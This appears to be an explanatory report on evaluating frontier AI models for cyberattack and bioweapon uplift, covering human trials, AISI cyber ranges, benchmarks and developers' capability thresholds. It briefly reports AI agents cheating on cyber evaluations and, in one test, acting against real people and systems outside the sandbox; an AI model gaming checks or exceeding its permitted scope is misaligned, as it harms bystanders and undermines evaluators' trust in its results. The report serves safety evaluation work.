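The best evidence from human participants comes from a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the trial, in which RAND tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants, who were either novices or people with more technical skill, attempted three complete attack chains. Half could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

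Access to AI had little clear effect on how many people finished a chain, and almost nobody in either arm finished the harder ones. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not statistically significant.

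These results don't rule out substantial uplift. If half of the participants were novices and 20% of novices without AI completed the easiest chain, the trial had only about a 42% chance of detecting an 18-point gain. The speed estimates may also understate how much time AI saves, because they cover only people who finished. If AI helps slower people finish, those people bring down the AI group's average speed.

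Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Active Site's beginners showed a similar pattern in the laboratory, where models seemed to help more people get started than finish. Novices' apparently larger gain conflicts with Hack The Box's finding that experienced teams gained most. RAND's comparison is more trustworthy because it used random assignment, but its participants consulted chatbots, while the Hack The Box teams had agents, which may require more skill to direct.

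Half of the people with AI in the trial had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The same models without safeguards might therefore have helped more.

### When the model can do the task itself

A month after publishing the trial, RAND showed that its result was already out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, running on models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and rarely solved the harder ones.

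A developer that relied on the human trial alone would have greatly underestimated the danger. A person using a chatbot can make mistakes in understanding its advice, carrying it out or reporting back. An agent avoids most of these problems because it runs a command and reads the result itself. Biology trials should include the limits on what users can do, because a person still has to do the physical work, but in software those limits may only show that people were using the model inefficiently.

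Sperisen and colleagues' agent, however, ran on newer models than the human participants had used, so both the model and the way it was used changed. The university competition gives better evidence that the way people use a model matters, because agents running on the same models outscored most human teams. One of RAND's agents also used progress that another model had left on a target, so some challenges may have been easier for it than for people.

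Sperisen and colleagues also say that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, because the researchers used simple instructions that required little knowledge of security. But they gave those instructions themselves and stepped in when a process got stuck, so the experiment does not show that novices would do equally well.

Testing models alone is also much cheaper and faster. The same challenges can be given to successive models, whereas a human trial would need new participants each time because people remember the answers. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, relies partly on a private set of challenges reused in this way, and reports that newer models can solve some that no earlier model could.

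Some tests without people are more informative than others. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to solve each of forty capture-the-flag challenges in a single response. Real attackers can try something, see what happens and try again, so a low score on such a test offers little reassurance. Amazon also had experts work with the model, which can reveal abilities that an automated test misses.

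If a model completes an attack alone, its developer has good reason for concern even without a human trial. OpenAI's Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra is based on this kind of ability. If the model fails alone, a person might still succeed with it by getting it past the step where it was stuck, so a human trial is most valuable when the model almost succeeds. Tests without people also don't measure uplift, which may be small if the attack is already easy with existing tools.

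### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI tests models alone on longer attacks in cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group, became the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

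The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos finished 6 of 10 in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI saw its performance as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models reliably. If both versions of Mythos Preview finished 45% of attempts on average, their results would still differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. A small improvement at each step can also greatly increase the chance of finishing a long attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of passing each step would finish 30% of attempts, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60%.

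In December, AISI reported results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. A model had to find one and take control of the research systems. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

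| Range and date of result | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

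According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of a single fast run. AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

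AISI had meant the models to begin outside the company's internal network, but a configuration error let them reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do inside a network, but weaker evidence that they could have got in.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't measure what the public versions would do. In July, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a comparable open-weight model could appear during 2027.

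### What a range leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. In a real organisation, staff might notice a 15-hour attack and stop it. Evaluators could partly make up for this by showing a security team the alerts from each run and asking which ones it would have acted on. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders, but warn that these are expensive and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

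Evaluators also choose the target and the goal, whereas a real attacker has to pick a target, learn what systems it uses and decide what is worth taking. The simulated company was small, used no cloud services and had no real employees. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company. A larger organisation may have stronger monitoring, but it may also have forgotten systems that nobody has updated.

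Range results can also mislead if a model succeeds in a way the evaluators didn't intend. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of successful runs instead of just counting successes.

Making a range safer can make it less realistic. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that it let agents go online during a cyber test, as a real attacker could. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter controls and live monitoring. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which an attacker would normally have.

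### How well ranges predict real attacks

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve performance. In some of its shorter tests, AISI sets a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time, and it accepts that this understates what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

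But the results are a floor only for what the models can do on a network like this one. Success against a real organisation could be lower, because a security team could stop a model that would otherwise have finished. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the tests don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

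The missing security team is probably the biggest gap in the evidence for a well-defended company. It matters much less for a small organisation with nobody watching its network, which may even be an easier target than the range. The result can therefore be a fairly good guide to the small organisation's risk even if it is a poor guide to the company's.

Earlier judgements about what models can't do have also gone out of date quickly. In early 2026, TechInformed covered the International AI Safety Report's view under the headline *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Zero Energy has since made that view out of date for simulated networks. Whether models can run such attacks on defended networks is still an open question, but attackers don't need full autonomy to benefit. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told TechInformed that attackers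 already use AI to find weaknesses and mount more attacks with less expertise.

AISI plans to run Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which will show how much starting inside helped the models. Adding a live security team to some runs would show how much of the models' success depends on nobody responding to the attack.

### What people can still add to a test

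AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results don't show whether a novice could direct the models. A novice might choose an unsuitable target, give a vague goal or stop the agent when it was about to succeed. Some students in the university competition repeatedly gave the assistant the same challenge without adding new information, which rarely worked.

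Researchers could measure this directly by comparing an agent's results when novices instruct it with its results when an expert does. The trial could be small if the difference was large. For example, if the agent succeeded 90% of the time with an expert's instructions and 60% with a novice's, about 32 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring uplift would also require a third group of novices without AI. If novices did nearly as well as experts, testing the model alone would be a good substitute for a human trial of that kind of attack.

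With experts, the main question is whether they can attack faster or reach more targets. Most human trials give each person one target at a time, so they can't show whether an expert could supervise several agents at once. A better measure would be

Expected successes = (hours available / hours of attention per attempt) × success rate

For example, an expert who spends 20 hours on each attempt and succeeds half the time would expect one success in a 40-hour week. If agents cut the expert's time to two hours per attempt but lowered the success rate to 30%, the expert would expect six. In a trial that compared only success rates, the expert would appear to do worse with the agents. These figures are invented, but the low cost of the Zero Energy runs makes such a case realistic.

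Human trials can also measure how much AI helps defenders, which tests of attacks leave out. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a crossover trial of AI help with fixing security flaws, with a target of 60 freelance software developers who are not security specialists. Running similar trials of attack and defence with the same models would show which side gains more. The risk might change even if both sides sped up equally, because a defender has to test and install a fix on every affected system, while an attacker may need only one system that was missed.

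## Faster tests used in place of trials

In cybersecurity, developers test models without human participants largely because a model can carry out an attack itself. In biology, they do so mainly because trials take too long. According to Luca Righetti's essay for METR, a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it. Active Site's laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

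SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) dates SecureBio's access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 26 October 2026, 22 days before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI also sent updated versions 11 days before the release. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, so a similar trial that began on the day SecureBio received access would have been less than halfway through at release.

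Three weeks was still enough time for quicker tests to lead to a change in the model. With the safety classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on one sensitive test, although earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

Fast tests do not always save much money compared with trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million, and that of FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 questions on research skills such as finding information in papers and databases, at $2.9 million. Evaluators can reuse a question set on each new model, but Righetti points out that models outscore experts on most question sets within months. If a $2.9 million test stayed useful for a year, it would save about $0.9 million compared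 with running two trials that year at Active Site's price.

### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about practical virology, such as why an experiment failed, and some of the questions include images. Experts score 21.6% under its strict marking. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, and GPT-6.2 Astra now scores about 61%.

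SecureBio obtained that score with classifiers off and excluded questions the model refused, so the score reflects the model's knowledge, not the help a member of the public would get. The model did equally well on a newer version of the test that is harder to solve by shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its lead over experts. It scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology but lower on molecular biology, so question sets no longer separate successive models very clearly.

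While models scored below experts, developers could cite the low scores as evidence that a model was unlikely to help much, since a model that doesn't know the answers can't teach them. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices substantial help in the laboratory. Suppose also that 95% of models that give such help outscore experts, and that 60% of models that don't give it outscore them too. The chance that the model helps is then

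If it outscores experts: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

If it doesn't: (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

These invented figures show why the same test can be good at ruling out danger but poor at detecting it. The test also becomes less useful as models improve. Once nearly every leading model outscores experts, another high score hardly changes the estimate, and developers no longer get the low scores that used to reassure them.

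A low score is reassuring only if the questions cover the help a novice needs and the evaluators got the model's best answers. A person may also combine a weak model with other sources. On one question set in Scale AI's planning trial, novices using models outscored the best model alone.

### Agents that use biological software

Evaluators have responded to these high scores by building tests closer to real work. Lee and colleagues at RAND tested whether AI agents running on seven models from 2026 could choose and operate specialised biological software. They wrote 61 questions about which tool to use and asked each one twice, first with a list of 53 tools and then without it. On the 32 questions that described what a tool should do, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they had the list. They did worse on the other 29, which described a biological goal and left the agent to work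 out what kind of tool it needed. Lee and colleagues caution that these questions may also have been harder in other ways.

The agents then had to operate two tools. For one, Lee and colleagues removed the tables of results from a published paper and its code, and asked agents to reproduce the missing numbers. Most of the models that attempted this sometimes succeeded, and their failures often came from a single mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of these requests or had them blocked by a filter, so the test provides little evidence about two of the models the researchers expected to be most capable.

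Lee and colleagues varied how much biological detail they put in the instructions to imitate users with different amounts of knowledge. More detail did not reliably improve the results. This is an easy way to represent novices and experts, but a real user does more than write the first message. Lee and colleagues suspect that a user who knew nothing about the software but checked the agent's work carefully could prevent many of the failures. If so, a person and an agent could do more together than the test suggests. A trial could settle this by comparing novices with and without an agent on the same tasks. Such a trial would still test only computer work, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether any protein the agents designed would function.

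### Real laboratory data

Many question sets use figures from scientific papers, which researchers choose because they are clear. OpenAI argues in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) that everyday laboratory work also involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Its new test, BioBasicsBench, has 100 routine tasks that use raw data. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company, and they include microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies.

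BioBasicsBench tests how well a model interprets photographs, a skill that a struggling novice would find useful. But the novice must first take and upload a photograph, and many of Active Site's participants never did. A high score would therefore show that a model can give this help, but not that a novice would get it.

Models are also better at interpreting results than at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench* (a different test from FutureHouse's), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might give such a hint without thinking, but a novice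 probably couldn't, so the same model may help experts much more. The scores are rough because each agent attempted each task only once. The criteria also follow what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

Average scores can also hide how reliable a model is. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a set of 99 questions about noisy biological data. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the 76 questions that at least one expert had solved, and it usually got each of these either right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. It scored 29.6% on the 23 that no expert had solved, and when it did solve one, it usually did so in only one or two of the five attempts. Someone able to check the answers could run the model several times and keep the correct one, but a novice would not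 know which answer to believe.

Other tests simulate laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of simulated work on harmless organisms, and recover from mistakes, with no human guidance after the start. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would indicate worrying uplift. Any cut-off would be largely a guess without evidence linking the test to what people can do.

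### A model that improved a real procedure

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment that included bench work. With the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI asked GPT-5 to improve a standard cloning method, here used to join a harmless gene to a carrier piece of DNA and put the result into bacteria. Over five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of the joining step, and scientists carried them out and reported the results to it. It also proposed 13 versions of the second step in a single round.

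The best combination yielded 79 times as many correct clones as the standard method from the same amount of DNA. Picking the best of many single measurements tends to exaggerate an effect, and several top candidates did perform less well when the scientists retested them. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from three further experiments on the winning versions.

This is good evidence that a model can suggest changes that work in a real laboratory. It doesn't measure uplift, because OpenAI compared the new procedure with the old one, not with what scientists could have achieved without GPT-5. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, so a team without the model might have found it. But scientists generally avoid handling these cells that way because they consider them fragile, so such a team might never have tried it. OpenAI could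 have tested this by giving a second team the same 57 attempts without the model.

The experiment also provides no evidence about novices, since trained scientists did the work. Red Queen Bio and a robotics company built a robot that could follow written instructions for the procedure. Using an early version of GPT-5's improvements, the robot achieved a 2.13-fold gain over the standard method, close to the 2.39-fold gain people achieved, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies. If such robots become reliable and easy to obtain, tests of a model's instructions will be better evidence of what a novice could accomplish.

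### Regular trials alongside fast tests

In his essay for METR, Righetti says he doesn't think developers can run a trial for every model. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, each covering several models. Developers would keep using fast tests for individual releases and use the trials to check what those tests' scores mean. He suggests running a continuous trial, with new participants recruited as new models come out, if decisions ever require constant evidence.

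Righetti's proposal applies only where a developer can largely reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is more helpful than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. He accepts that a higher risk may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely. He does not extend this to irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, or to cases where the potential harm is too great or the next trial is too far away.

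If trials started every six months and lasted eight weeks, it could take about eight months to get data on a model released just after one began, and longer to analyze it. By then, open-weight models might have caught up, and tightening the original model's safeguards would achieve less. AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up within four to seven months on cyber tasks. Developers would also need their safeguards ready in advance, as Righetti recommends, because classifiers can take months to build.

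### Checking a fast test against trials

To validate a fast test, researchers would have to show that models that score higher on it also produce more uplift in trials. Only two laboratory trials with novices have been published so far, Los Alamos's and Active Site's, and they differed in tasks, participants and models. Evidence from 2025 is also discouraging, because novices' large gains on written virology questions did not clearly carry over to Active Site's core tasks.

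Suppose researchers repeated the same trial with successive generations of models and calculated the correlation between test scores and measured uplift. With two trials, the correlation would always be perfect because a straight line fits any two points. With three, the results would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six. The table shows how strong the observed correlation would have to be to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

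| Number of trials | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.53 |

If the true correlation were 0.7, researchers would need about 14 trials for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take seven years at two a year. Even this is optimistic because each trial measures uplift imprecisely. If ρ is the true correlation and R is the share of the variation in measured uplift that reflects real differences between models, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

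r = ρ√R

If half the variation were due to chance, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.5, and the number of trials needed would rise to about 30.

A strong correlation between test scores and uplift could also be misleading. Newer models tend to score higher on almost everything, and Righetti notes that scores in different fields appear to be highly correlated. If uplift also rose over time, scores on virology questions, scores on coding puzzles and the model's release date might all predict it equally well. Researchers would need to show that a biology test predicts uplift better than the release date does.

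Comparing several models in one trial could speed up progress, if they included an older model with a high score and a newer one with a low score. Everyone would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the newer models would no longer always have the higher scores. Five models and a control arm, with 75 people each, would require 450 people, about three times as many as Active Site recruited. Five results would still be few, but they would be much easier to compare than results from five separate trials.

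Another option is to validate tests of single steps. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed Active Site's cloning task and found that everyone who completed it had started from a workable choice of DNA. Researchers could give new models the questions that participants asked and use the share of answers that lead to a workable choice as a prediction. A single trial could then check this prediction against many participants' decisions, instead of providing only one data point. The method would work best for a participant's first question, since later questions depend on how the model answered the earlier ones.

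## How results are turned into capability thresholds

No single trial or fast test settles whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so the developer has to weigh the results together. Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. Developers have mostly written the "if" part of such commitments without numbers, so it can be unclear when a commitment applies.

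### The current wording

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists could use the model to do everything from design to dissemination.

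OpenAI set its High and Critical levels in 2025 and was revising them in August 2026. To reach High in biology and chemistry, a model must be able to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches that level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm.

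| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model has to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it | Tools of 2023 (in Anthropic's 2025 tests) |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |
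| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work itself | – |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

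None of these definitions quantifies "significantly" or "meaningfully", and their differences could change whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold. A physics graduate has the basic background that Anthropic describes but perhaps not the *relevant* one that OpenAI requires. OpenAI's High level covers only creating the threat, while CB-1 also includes deployment, so a laboratory trial is more direct evidence for the High level. Google classifies people by resources instead of skill, so a virologist working alone on a small budget would count as a low-resourced actor. Any given model should also show the most uplift against Google's baseline, because that baseline excludes the help that chatbots were already giving in 2023.

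The cyber thresholds have less in common. OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Tests of a model working alone, without human participants, can show whether it reaches this level. Google's critical level again requires uplift and additional expected harm on a severe scale, so testing for it requires a comparison with what attackers could do before. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyber-attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

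### Anthropic's cut-offs of 2025

Anthropic came closest to setting a numerical threshold for uplift in its 2025 trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. It attributed these figures to a threat analysis but didn't show the calculation. Anthropic accepted that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, but used a similar cut-off to be conservative.

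The control group averaged 25% on the grading rubric, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70 times. Opus 4's uplift was below the figure that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out that the model had crossed its threshold.

That reading was sensible, because the trial was too small to distinguish an uplift of 2.5 from one of 2.8. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Even if the ± figures describe only the variation between individuals, which is the most favourable interpretation, nine people per group would give a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

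No model could have reached the upper cut-off of a fivefold uplift, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this meant the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the difference could be at most 0.75. If it meant the score of the group with the model, that group would have needed to score 80%.

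Anthropic combined the trial with other tests, which had cut-offs of their own.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' acquisition plans | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1, model alone | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% (best of five attempts) |
| Virology task 2, model alone | Same | 72% (allowing five attempts) |
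| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 |

One result was above its upper cut-off and another was far below the level of concern. The virology question set no longer helped with the decision because Anthropic's previous model had already scored higher than the experts. Anthropic published no rule for combining these results, so the decision rested on judgement.

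The current policy openly relies on judgement. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers for a "strong argument" that risk is low. This avoids false precision but also removes a useful constraint. A developer that has committed to even a rough number must explain any decision to set it aside, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

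### Expected harm

A ratio can't set a threshold by itself, because the danger also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success does. For one kind of attack,

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The following figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
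| No model | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Model A: fivefold uplift | 10 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Model B: twofold uplift, five times as many attempts | 50 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A harder attack, no model | 10 | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| A harder attack, fivefold uplift | 10 | 0.0005% | 10,000 | 0.5 |

Model A has the larger uplift, but model B does more harm because more people decide the attack is worth trying when they have access to it. An uplift trial can't detect this effect, since researchers decide how many people take part. The extra attempts might come from less able people, which would lower the average chance of success, but in this example B would still do more harm than A unless that average fell by at least half. A fivefold uplift adds 400 expected deaths in the easier attack but fewer than one in the harder attack.

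A developer could work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. Let A be the number of attempts without the model, p the chance that each succeeds, and D the damage per success. If the model multiplies the chance of success by U and the number of attempts by k, the additional expected harm is ApD(kU − 1). To keep this below a limit H, the uplift has to stay below

U = (1 + H / ApD) / k

Suppose the limit is 100 additional deaths a year. For the easier attack, the highest acceptable uplift is 2 if the number of attempts doesn't change, but only 1.33 if attempts rise by half. For the harder attack, it is about 1,000 if attempts don't change. A single cut-off such as 5 therefore implies particular assumptions about attempts, success and damage, and outsiders can't judge it without knowing those assumptions.

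Google's wording is closest to this calculation, since its critical levels refer to additional expected harm. But in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes such estimates as highly uncertain because there is little historical data. The company uses them mainly to indicate the scale of possible harm and decide which scenarios matter most, and they are probably not reliable enough to support more than that.

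Attempts are especially hard to count. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* covers a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described stopping several scientists whose research could have helped develop biological weapons. One was preparing a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. The company couldn't always tell weapons research from legitimate medical research such as vaccine development. These cases are evidence that people with training seek this kind of help, but they include only the people Anthropic caught and don't give a usable number for A.

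Forecasts provide another way to connect uplift to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. The two figures are compatible if most of the existing risk comes from people whom the model wouldn't help much, or from causes such as accidents. If s is the share of the risk that comes from people who get the fivefold uplift, and nothing else changes, then

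1 + 4s = 2

so s is one quarter. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and if they also expected more attempts, the implied share would be smaller.

This finding suggests that Anthropic's upper cut-off of 5 corresponds roughly to a doubling of risk, but whether a doubling is tolerable depends on the starting risk. If the chance of an outbreak that would kill a million people rose from 1 in 1,000 a year to 2 in 1,000, the expected toll would rise by 1,000 deaths a year. The finding also depends on the forecasters' judgement, and forecasters overestimated how many of Active Site's novices would succeed.

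### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Developers have often applied stricter safeguards without concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for example, described its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) had reported in June that OpenAI executives expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High in biology, and that the company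 was worried about "novice uplift".

The logic resembles buying insurance. If q is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards, a developer should apply them when

q × L > C

If L is 50 times C, a 2% chance is enough to justify safeguards, so a developer can act on evidence that falls far short of proof. But C includes the harm to scientists whose legitimate questions go unanswered, so applying safeguards to every model regardless of evidence would also be a mistake.

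OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, so the label is not evidence that the model gave novices uplift. A later model with the same label may be far more capable. Precautionary labels can also reduce a developer's incentive to pay for uplift trials, because once it applies the safeguards to every leading model, a trial showing that novices gain a great deal would change little about the release.

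It is hard to establish afterwards whether the precaution was necessary. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic now says Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user do dangerous biological research. But the 2025 decision was about people with basic training, so this doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model had Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Less than a month after the announcement, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, which it could do without waiting for a human trial.

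Google applies its caution earlier, through "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) quotes Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, as saying in July that the company wouldn't launch a model that had reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards. It also reports her view that none had reached that level. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their leading models as able to help novices with known weapons. The companies are assessing different models, but they are also asking different questions. A company can be unable to rule out uplift and still believe that its model adds no expected harm on a severe scale.

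### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it thinks the model, without its safeguards, can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This seems to conflict with its judgment that the model reaches only CB-1, and not CB-2, the threshold for well-resourced teams.

Both can be true, because uplift and substitution are different. Suppose that an attack has six steps and that a well-resourced team without a top specialist has a 0.7 chance of passing five of them but only a 0.02 chance of passing the design step. Its overall chance is

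0.7^5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.3%

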